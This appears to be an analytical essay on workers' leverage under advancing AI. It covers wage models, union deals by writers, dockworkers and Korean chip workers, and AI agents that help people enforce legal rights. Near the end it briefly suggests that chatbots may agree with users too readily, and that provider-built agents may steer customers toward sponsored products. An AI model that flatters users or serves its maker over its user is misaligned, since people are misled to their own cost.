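Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce exactly what they used to. If they had been earning less than the value of that output outside the zone, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already maximize total output, so workers outside the zone must be earning at least as much as before AGI.

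This proof concerns total wages, so some workers can lose badly. It also allows wages to fall from a temporary peak, like the drop from 1.96 to 0.5 in the table, because Restrepo compares the outcome with the world before AGI. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but a village without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to bid against data centres for both. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and rents together would still rise, which helps people who own land.

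It could take a long time to get there. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. But the comparison is crude, because AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a calculator does for arithmetic.

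Two papers question whether AI will take over every bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that some things people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room, are hard for machines. It shows that human labour stays necessary if even one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing power. Narayanan considers the paradox neither true nor useful, and a single task is a weak basis for everyone's livelihood. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is verification. It predicts that firms that deploy AI agents without enough human checking will produce work that looks useful but damages the economy, so people will still be needed. Software companies have begun to test that claim.

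### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change during that transition. They divide work into elementary tasks, rank these by the computing power a machine would need to do them, and combine them using a formula like the one above with an elasticity below 1. In the model, wages first rise and then fall as machines take over more tasks.

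Wages start to fall before machines can do everything. Displaced workers move into the remaining human tasks until these no longer pay a premium, and some then have to compete directly with machines. In one calculation, the economy has ten times as much capital (such as machines and buildings) as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Workers would have little warning, because their pay would be rising fastest shortly before it collapsed.

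Investment can delay the fall in wages, since more machines make the remaining human work scarcer. Korinek and Suh simulate four automation scenarios. If the fraction of tasks only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, wages keep rising and output grows by about 2% a year. If machines can do every task within twenty years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail stays human, so wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. The timing depends on assumed numbers, but slow diffusion clearly helps wages in these simulations, as well as giving people time to organise. In a revised abstract, Korinek and Suh say that there is always enough work if automation proceeds slowly enough.

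Scarce natural resources limit wages even in the mild scenario. Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though machines still cannot do some tasks.

Economists who are optimistic about work often point to new tasks. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, models an economy in which automation takes work away from people while innovation creates new work that people do better than machines. Automation also makes labour cheaper, which encourages firms to invent new uses for it. Many jobs, such as digital media marketer and dance therapist, barely existed in 1950.

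Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old elementary tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new job, but it consists of choosing a goal, writing, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could do all of these could take the new job as soon as it appeared. This is a good argument against expecting new tasks to preserve human work after full automation. It is much weaker while AI is still bad at some of the elementary tasks, which may be the case for a long time.

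### Comparative advantage and its exception

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at every task, because computing power will always be limited and its owners will put it to the most valuable use.

In his example, an hour-long appointment with an AI doctor uses one gigaflop of computing and is worth $1,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the AI does the engineering and the patient sees the human doctor. The human doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning she gives up less by practising it, even though the AI is five times better.

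Her comparative advantage does not protect her earnings. Suppose extra computing power lowers the value of a gigaflop in engineering to $900, making it worthwhile to use AI for appointments too. If five of her appointments do as much good as one with the AI, she can charge at most a fifth of $900, or $180. If the value of a gigaflop fell to $5, she could charge at most $1. She would still have a comparative advantage and could still have a job. *Why I'm worried about job loss* concludes that comparative advantage guarantees nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

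Smith replies that cheap AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI and keeps computing power valuable. Restrepo partly agrees, since computing power never becomes free in his model. But he also points out that a large enough trading partner makes both goods and sets their relative price. AI would be that partner, so people's wages would stay tied to the cost of replacing them while the rest of the economy grew.

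Smith acknowledges that his argument could fail if people and AI compete for the same resources. Computing power limits only AI, but people and data centres both need energy and land. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles arrived, because people had better uses for the urban land and the hours of care that horses required. If AI's owners could easily turn energy into more AI, they might bid up energy prices until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* thinks this would be the normal outcome whenever AI can do the same work with fewer physical resources than it takes to keep a person alive.

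Smith thinks it unlikely, partly because chip factories, whose cost doubles about every four years, are a tighter limit than energy. He also expects governments to step in. When he reposted the essay two years later, he described it as a case for some kind of limit on data centres. People would then keep their economic value partly because they had enough political influence to win such a limit. A government that no longer depended on them would have less reason to grant it, so in the case Smith fears most, comparative advantage cannot give citizens leverage independently of their political influence.

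### Human by preference or by law

Customers may want a human even when a machine does the job as well. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if the machine did the job much better, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Patients mostly want to get well, but people go to a concert or a religious confession partly for the person, so his example applies less well there. Restrepo does expect live performance and hospitality to remain largely human, but without rising wages.

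Society can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that machines could do but people choose to keep, perhaps including the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible. But reserving work means giving up more output over time. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. It starts doing so after year 14, and the economy loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

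The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A rule like this can make human work a bottleneck even where the technology doesn't require it. If a permit is invalid without an official's signature, officials can stop permits by refusing to sign. Their leverage depends on how many decisions one official may sign in a day and whether anyone checks that the official has read them.

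### Early evidence from software and hiring

Programmers faced this problem before most officials did. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

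A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to reverse or repair changes more often than before.

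This result poses a problem for *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Checking did become the scarce step, but the company overcame that limit with less human checking, and the usual signs of bad code did not increase. Harm may still appear later, for instance when someone has to modify code that no one on the team understands. He and colleagues also caution that developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, and that a company with no limits on AI spending is an unusually favourable case.

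Other projects also skip reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, though it also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A human check is a weak source of leverage if managers can drop it whenever it slows them down.

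Bottlenecks further along the process have been harder to remove. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. In the formula above, with equal weights, these figures would imply an elasticity of about 0.3, so coding and the other work behind a release would be strong complements. This estimate is rough because 180% is the largest effect they found and firms may learn to release software faster. The weak response in downloads suggests that users' attention, which earns no wage, was also scarce.

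Young workers have fared worse than their colleagues. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is consistent with experienced staff keeping the bottleneck tasks, such as judging whether work is good enough, while AI takes over what juniors used to do. The finding doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. If the gap lasts, fewer people will acquire the experience that makes senior staff hard to replace. Senior staff would then become scarcer and could ask for more, while their potential successors would have less bargaining power.

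### Whose leverage is it?

Labour's share of income can be 99% even if nearly all of that share goes to a few people. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, an ever smaller fraction of them may earn ever higher wages while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine would earn. A government that taxed those wages would still depend on human work, but only that of the small group, and it could neglect everyone else almost as safely as a government funded by oil revenue could.

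*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models bargaining between people and AI systems with goals of their own. In this model, a group has leverage only if it controls something that AI cannot get elsewhere, so even scarce, essential skills are not enough if several groups can supply them. If those groups are identical, they can undercut one another, and each receives only what it would have had without a deal. In one numerical example, a small group with sole control of an essential input stays better off than before AI until AI is almost independent of people, while the rest of the population has to rely on AI's goodwill much earlier. Mohseni says the same reasoning applies if AI remains a tool and people bargain with those who control it.

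Spreading the benefits of scarcity conflicts with using scarcity as leverage. If anybody can retrain as a surgeon, many people can share in surgeons' high pay, but hospitals can replace surgeons who strike. If few people can retrain, surgeons can win almost any demand, and other citizens are among those who bear the burden, through their taxes or longer waits for treatment.

A large union whose members are hard to replace avoids part of this conflict, and so do essential workers who strike on behalf of others. But they would have to act early, like the strikers in the invented budget. This is because Restrepo expects the highest wage premiums to go to workers whose tasks AI cannot do yet, and to disappear once AI can do them.

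## Writers, dockworkers and chip workers: bargaining over automation

Hollywood screenwriters, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, and South Korean chip workers have struck bargains while their employers still needed them. The writers won rules on how studios may use AI, the dockworkers won a temporary ban on full automation, and the chip workers won a share of the profits from the AI boom.

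### Writers: protecting the price of a script

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its members feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire writers only to revise them, which pays much less. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, a member of the union's bargaining committee, who thought the studios might say "we don't need you" before the next negotiation in 2026.

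A writers' strike hurts studios slowly, because they can keep releasing films and series they have already made. That helps explain why a deal took nearly five months. But the studios couldn't replace the writers with software in that time.

The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, lists the terms the union won. AI doesn't count as a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for work that writers are paid and credited for. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay, it must treat her as the first writer and cannot pay her only a rewrite fee. It must also tell her which material came from AI, and it cannot make her use AI. The union reserved the right to argue that training AI on members' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

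As VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI* pointed out, the writers did not win a veto over studios' use of AI. Their terms remove much of what a studio would save by having AI write a first draft for a person to fix, but don't require the studio to commission any particular number of scripts.

The 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026. In early April, after weeks of talks and no strike, the union and the studios agreed on a new one, which lasts four years instead of the usual three (Fortune, 2026). It keeps the 2023 AI terms and adds one about training. Under the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026), a studio must notify the union if it sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on writers' work to create new outputs. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". It cannot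 block the licence, and the clause guarantees writers no payment. A studio that trains its own model on the scripts doesn't have to give notice under this clause.

The union made larger gains on health care. According to the WGA's summary of the contract, its health fund will receive at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The fund needed help partly because the industry had shrunk and had fewer jobs, although the summary doesn't list AI as a cause. Members will pay higher premiums, and from July 2027 they will have to earn more to qualify for coverage. The writers kept the rules they had won, but those rules applied to less work. The quick settlement could mean that studios feared another strike or that writers could not afford one.

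According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the actors' union also negotiated its own AI protections in 2023, and AI remained a central issue in the 2026 contracts.

### Dockworkers: a ban until 2030 and a delay for everything else

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, so during a strike a shipping company cannot just switch to the next port down the coast. The union went on strike from 1 to 3 October 2024. According to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract*, the strike raised shipping prices and caused backlogs at three dozen ports. The two sides settled wages that month but did not agree on automation until January 2025. Between the two agreements, President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders and sided with them, speaking out against automating ports.

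The *Master Contract* between the dockworkers' union, the ILA, and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment until 30 September 2030. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban doesn't cover a machine with one person at the controls. A separate clause bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. These terms fall short of the "full protections against automation" that the union's president, Harold Daggett, claims in a quote in The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*.

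Terminals may use remote-controlled cranes to stack containers in the yard. A dockworker must still control how each crane moves cargo, and the terminal must have at least one operator per machine whenever it is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

The union can delay most other new technology but can't refuse it. The employer must announce its plan and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the matter. The dispute then goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must issue a ruling, binding on both sides, within 30 days of the end of the proceedings. The process can take about seven months, plus the time spent in arbitration proceedings.

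A terminal that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day. That is about what twenty dockworkers earn in an eight-hour day at $63 an hour, the top basic rate in the contract's final year. A system that replaced a hundred people could therefore save an operator more than the fine. The union's stronger protection is its right to withhold labour if an operator refuses to acknowledge a violation.

The same contract contains a much older settlement over automation. Shipping containers let workers away from the docks pack and unpack cargo that dockworkers used to handle piece by piece. In 1960, arbitrators ordered employers to pay up to $1 a ton for containers that other workers had packed or unpacked. Employers still pay this royalty, plus two more of $1 a ton from 1971 and 1977. Two of the three fund extra pay for dockworkers, and the other funds their health care.

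These royalties show that a payment won early can last for decades after the technology has become standard. However, the first royalty's top rate is still a dollar, so inflation has removed most of its value. The extra pay also goes only to eligible people who work under the contract, so a young person who might have become a dockworker if containers had not spread gets nothing.

The 2024 settlement divides its gains unevenly too. The top basic rate rises from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, but people who joined in the first two years start at $27, and it takes four qualifying years to reach the top rate. According to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, the contract covers 24,000 workers, and Daggett put its total value at up to $35 billion. Shipping companies may pass some of this cost on to people who buy imported goods.

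### Chip workers: a share of profits

The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung are the world's largest makers of memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge numbers. Their workers bargained mainly over the profits from AI and less over whether machines would replace them.

In September 2025, SK Hynix stopped capping its profit-sharing bonus at 1,000% of base salary and agreed to put 10% of annual operating profit into a bonus pool. It would pay 80% of each bonus in the same year and the rest over the next two. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Delegates Approve Agreement on the 4th, Signing Ceremony on the 5th*, 95.4% of union delegates approved the deal, which was meant to last ten years. Cho and Song (2026), in *SK Hanik, with '700 Million Performance Bonuses,' Agrees to Pay 60%*, calculated that an annual profit of 250 trillion won would give each employee an average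 of 710 million won, or about half a million US dollars.

Within a year, management wanted to pay 60% of the bonus in company shares. The union objected that this revised the ten-year agreement and made employees bear the risk of a falling share price, Edaily reported. Members rejected the proposal by 25 votes out of about 15,000, then accepted an even split between cash and shares in September 2026. Kwon (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결…함께 머리 맞대고 헤쳐 나갈 것"* that the company also promised to make up the loss if the shares had fallen by the first day workers could sell them. Workers kept the 10% share, but they had to defend the terms of the ten-year agreement after only one year.

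SK Hynix's bonuses prompted a dispute at Samsung, where the union demanded 15% of operating profit and planned an 18-day strike by about 48,000 workers. Samsung would have struggled to replace them, since some of its staff had already left for SK Hynix. The government mediated, and the two sides settled about an hour before the strike was due to begin on 21 May 2026. The Straits Times' *Samsung shares soar with strike averted* reports that Samsung agreed to set aside about 10.5% of operating profit for bonuses in its chip division, paid in shares for at least ten years. The bonuses depend on the division earning over 200 trillion won a year until 2028, and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035.

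According to Engadget's *Samsung union suspends strike after reaching tentative deal on bonuses*, South Korea's prime minister had said the strike could cause direct losses of up to 1 trillion won. That is about 56 billion won a day, while Samsung was earning about 600 billion a day in operating profit. The new bonuses would cost at least 21 trillion won in any year the division met its first target, although Samsung might have paid some of that anyway. If direct losses had been Samsung's only concern, it would have done better to let the workers strike.

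The prime minister estimated that the total economic damage could reach 100 trillion won if Samsung had to scrap chips already in production. Samsung also accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, so the government had a strong reason to press for a settlement. The workers' leverage therefore came partly from how much a strike would have hurt everyone else.

### Colleagues left out

Samsung's phone and appliance workers gained far less. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that the deal paid some chip workers up to 100 times as much as phone workers, and that about 18,000 members then left the largest union. The union lost its majority status, which weakened its claim to speak for the workforce.

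The dispute continued in November. Phone and appliance workers rallied at Samsung's main campus on 5 November to demand cash compensation and joint bargaining for 2027. Their division had just reported a quarterly loss of 800 billion won, according to Webtekno's *Samsung’da Prim Gerginliği*, so it had no profits for them to share. On 4 November, organisers had applied to form a sixth union at the company, which would probably focus on the same division, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026).

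Workers at other companies took up the chip workers' demands. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) describes unions in the car and heavy industries demanding large profit-sharing bonuses and protection from AI. But each union still had to win its own deal, and a company with small profits has little to share.

### Why employers automate a chokepoint

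Workers whose labor is scarce can command high wages, but high wages also make replacing them more attractive. If a dockworker's basic wage rises from $39 to $63 an hour, pay for a 2,080-hour year rises from about $81,000 to $131,000. Suppose a machine could do the job for $100,000 a year. It would lose the employer money at the old wage but save $31,000 a year at the new one. If the employer also expects a strike every six years that costs it $60,000 per worker, avoiding strikes is worth another $10,000 a year per worker.

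The employer gains that last $10,000 only if the machines can keep running without the union. A terminal that automates nine jobs in ten saves on wages, but it is just as exposed to a strike if the remaining workers can still stop the cranes. The fear of strikes therefore gives employers a reason to want full rather than partial automation. The dock contract bans them from installing fully automated systems before October 2030, but manufacturers can keep improving those systems in the meantime.

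Profit sharing gives a company less incentive to automate than higher salaries do. If SK Hynix replaces a worker, it saves her salary but must still put 10% of its profit into the bonus pool. If the union had won the same money as higher salaries, each job cut would have saved the company far more. But job cuts also leave fewer people to share the same pool, which gives the remaining workers a financial reason to accept them.

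These three cases can't show how much strikes or higher wages speed up automation. Employers were already interested in automation before the disputes, and the contracts limit what some of them can do. After 2030, researchers could learn more by comparing investment at these ports with investment at similar ports where wages rose less.

### Most workers have weaker positions

All three groups could stop something valuable, had a union to coordinate them, and worked under laws that let them strike. An office worker whose employer can shift her tasks to another branch has much less power, even if she belongs to a union. Better organising tools, including AI, could help workers act together but would not make them harder to replace.

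A court can also take away a union's chokepoint by barring strikes there. Samsung Biologics makes medicines using living cells, and an interruption can ruin a batch. In October 2026, the Seoul High Court barred strikes in all nine core production stages and required normal staffing to continue, according to Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Court Rules to protect Samsung Biologics manufacturing processes*. An earlier ruling had covered at least the last three stages. About 500 union members then went on strike in permitted areas such as logistics and quality control. The company said the strike had not disrupted production, according to UA.News' *Samsung Biologics union to vote on joining FKTU*.

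The risk of spoilage helped the workers at Samsung Electronics but worked against those at Samsung Biologics. When a strike could do severe damage, the employer has a reason to settle, but a court or government also has a reason to forbid the strike. Such a ban can be justified because patients benefit from an uninterrupted supply of medicine, even though it leaves the workers with little leverage.

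The writers' and dockworkers' contracts end in 2030, and each group will then have to renegotiate with whatever leverage it has left. Samsung's bonus plan runs until 2035, but it pays out only if profits stay high, and only to people who still work there. Workers can keep the shares they have received even if the company later replaces them, and they can also save or invest a cash bonus. Whether they are paid in cash or shares therefore matters less than how much they keep while their work is still in demand.

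## Personal AI advisers and agents

Almost everyone has rights they don't use. A tenant may not know that her landlord owes her part of her deposit, or may decide that the money isn't worth the trouble. If AI gave everyone expert help with law, tax, benefits, contracts and officials, people could use such rights far more often. An AI adviser explains what to do, while an agent can also send the letters and file the claim. Unlike the power to close a port or halt a chip factory, which few people have, this leverage doesn't depend on being hard to replace at work, so it could in principle outlast the need for human labour.

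### Cheaper bargaining

The tenant has to find out what she is owed, file a claim and negotiate, or search for another flat if she would rather leave. Economists call the costs of these tasks transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could do much of this work very cheaply. People usually want to finish a negotiation because their time is limited, but an agent can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. Agents could also reduce the profits companies make from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match how much they call. If customers' agents compare rival offers every month, a company has more reason to treat its existing customers well.

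Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds an ambitious political vision on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without regulation. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the AI agent of a family whose child has asthma charges diesel trucks a fee to enter the street. Each truck's agent works out whether paying is cheaper than taking another route, and a neighbour in labour gets through for free.

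When a deal needs everyone's consent, people are tempted to hold out for more. If a developer needs every homeowner to agree, Krier suggests that each one privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software turn these figures into one offer at the same price for all. An owner could still gain by exaggerating, though Krier argues otherwise. If nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth wants $30,000, the common price has to be $30,000. The tenth could enter $35,000 and collect $5,000 more if the developer still agreed. Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, which might discourage exaggeration, but somebody would have to impose that tax.

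Organisers have begun to try out such agents. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a community experiment inspired partly by Krier's essay. Personal agents introduce people with shared interests, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. These tasks are easier than bargaining with a company that wants to keep a customer's money.

### A claim for $400

Suppose a phone company wrongly charges a customer $400. A lawyer would cost her $600 and an AI agent $20, and each side pays its own costs whoever wins. Hiring the lawyer would leave her $200 worse off even if she won. With the agent, the claim is worth bringing if she has more than a 5% chance of winning.

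If she has a 60% chance of winning, the claim is worth $240 on average, or $220 after she pays for the agent. The company expects to lose the same $240, plus perhaps $20 in its own costs. Both sides therefore do better if they settle for an amount between $220 and $260. When a lawyer was her only option, the company could offer her nothing, because it knew she wouldn't sue. If it has overcharged 10,000 people, its expected bill rises from almost nothing to over $2 million, which gives it a good reason to stop overcharging.

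But the company can use agents too.

| | Her cost | Her chance of winning | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hires a lawyer | $600 | 60% | −$360 |
| Only she has an agent | $20 | 60% | $220 |
| Both sides have agents | $20 | 30% | $100 |
| Both have agents, and the company drags out the dispute | $200 | 30% | −$80 |

If the company's agent finds better arguments and halves her chance of winning, she should still bring the claim. If it also demands more documents and files more objections, so that her own agent has to do ten times the work, she should give up. Suppose these tactics cost the company $200 as well. That is more than the $120 it could expect to lose to her, so they aren't worth using in a single dispute. But if the company fought 100 customers this way for $20,000, and the other 9,900 heard about it and gave up, it would save about $1.2 million.

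A small-claims court that allowed each side one short statement would prevent this tactic. The customer's leverage may therefore depend more on the court's procedure than on the quality of her agent.

### An arms race in legal services

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the slow-diffusion argument to law. It distinguishes legal outputs, such as contracts and motions, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. In a contest, the outcome often depends on whether your lawyer is better than the other side's. If AI helps both sides write more, each may need more legal work to get the same result.

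Curl and colleagues cite as a precedent discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the parties exchange documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also created far more of them, and litigants can use excessive requests to raise each other's costs. Among the 200 largest US companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove digitisation caused the increase. Contracts have also grown longer, with merger agreements going from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

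This objection is weaker where people have no help. In American debt-collection cases, over 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. Responding isn't complicated, so a simple adviser could make a large difference before any arms race began. New York offers defendants a tick-box form, but it asks whether they want to invoke "laches", meaning that the other side waited too long to sue. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a court to protect the volunteers from the state's ban on legal work by non-lawyers. The court agreed, but an appeals court overturned the protection. Nobody yet knows whether such bans cover AI advisers.

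Even if legal work were free, people would still have to wait for judges. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction by Yonathan Arbel, a legal scholar, that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Judges could take longer to decide cases, delegate more of them, or make it harder to get into court. The customer with the $400 claim might settle for far less if the alternative were a three-year wait.

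### Evidence from complaints and lawsuits

The clearest evidence that AI helps people win money or other relief comes from complaints about financial companies to a US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin analysed 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024. They estimate that using a language model raises the chance of a favourable response by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Their statistical method is meant to separate the effect of AI from other differences between users and non-users.

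Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database yields payout of $1,470* describes separate research on nearly two million complaints. If each extra success from using AI yielded $1,470, using AI would be worth about $100 per complaint, although some of the relief may not be monetary. The research found that richer and better-educated consumers were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund and attach evidence. A chatbot can advise anyone to do both, which may be part of why it helps.

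The benefit could shrink as more people use AI. Companies used to be able to take a well-argued letter as a sign that its writer had put in some effort and might persist, but they may stop doing so once everyone can produce such letters. Companies can also use AI to write their replies.

Results in court are less encouraging. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. The share in which at least one party had no lawyer rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all the increase came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work.

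Among cases that ended within 180 days, people without lawyers still won less than 1% of the time. The share ending in a settlement rose from about 20% to 23%, and the share they clearly lost fell from 19% to 13%. Because there were many more cases, settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter by mid-2025. Some of these people may have received money they would not otherwise have pursued, although the court data don't show how much.

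Shah and Levy also found signs of an arms race. The average number of docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of a case rose by 38% where someone had no lawyer and by 23% where both sides had lawyers. Cases didn't take longer to finish, so the courts had absorbed the extra work so far.

It is harder to tell how much of this AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to other possible causes, including rising household debt and federal agencies that stopped enforcing the law on people's behalf. It also questions whether software can reliably detect AI-written text in legal documents. If debt mainly leads to people being sued, it doesn't explain the pattern well, because the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The drop in federal enforcement fits better, since it would give people more reason to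 sue for themselves, but it can't explain the rise before 2025. The detection software flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false positives are unlikely to explain why it flagged 18% in early 2026.

AI-written legal complaints don't seem to do better in court than others. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used writing style to identify likely AI-written complaints by people without lawyers in civil rights cases and a group of other cases based on statutes. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged complaints cited more law, but how often plaintiffs won did not differ significantly. Perhaps AI adds citations without the facts a judge needs, or chatbots encourage people to bring weak claims by agreeing with them too readily. If the problem is weak claims, AI could still be helping people whose claims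 are strong.

Plaintiffs who filed the flagged complaints were more often first-time filers (79.4% against 70.2%), so the increase isn't just a few habitual litigants filing more. But the poorest people don't seem to be the cause. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% before generative AI to 35.9% afterwards.

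Filing a complaint with the regulator may be a better use of AI than filing a lawsuit, because a complaint is simpler and a public agency watches how the company responds. But the agency can withdraw its help. Georgetown Law reports that by October 2025 the Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and gutted its complaint programme.

### Whom does the agent obey?

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives". Such agents must be aligned to individual users, so that each pursues its own user's wishes instead of those of the company that built it or the website it visits. Krier would set limits in layers. The law prohibits certain actions for all agents, the provider adds its own terms, and the agent serves its user within those bounds.

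Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A shop's own agent is convenient and has better access to the shop's data, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. An agent that customers bring can compare several shops, but a shop can slow it down or block it. Few people will build their own agent, so most will use one made by a company. If that company offers the agent for free and earns its money from advertising, it also has a reason to steer customers.

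Krier expects competition to solve this because users will abandon an agent that serves them badly, but they can do that only if they notice. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that a shopper can't see whether her agent found the best offer or had an incentive to promote a sponsored product. Legal advice is even harder to judge, since a client who loses can't easily tell whether the advice was bad or the case was weak. Krier also wants agents to learn their users' preferences over many years, which would make it hard to switch providers unless users could transfer what their agent had learned. Outside tests, or a legal duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients, would therefore protect users better than competition alone.

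Governments can also limit what agents do. Utah and Arizona both let companies offer legal services under looser rules. Arizona kept its programme despite lawyers' objections, and the number of authorised providers grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tightened its requirements, although its regulator had received only twenty complaints, and its number of providers fell from 39 to 11.

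### Opponents with better agents

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) points out that an agent's success can depend on which agents other people use. Krier is optimistic that ordinary people will keep up, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Unlike phones, though, agents can be used against each other in court. If an agent argues better with more computing power, a company can outspend its customer on each dispute.

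Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computing power to diminish eventually. This should help people with simple claims, because even a richer opponent can find only a few good arguments about a $400 phone bill. Extra computing power is likely to stay useful for longer in a dispute over a merger or a patent. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help* quotes a former managing partner of a large law firm who fears that AI will widen the gap in access to justice if only rich clients can afford the best tools. It also describes legal technology companies that use income from corporate clients to subsidise cheaper or free versions of their products.

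Krier proposes that governments give people vouchers for AI agents, much as they pay for public defenders. Officials might be tempted to exclude disputes with the government itself. But public defenders are an encouraging precedent, because the state pays them to oppose it in court.

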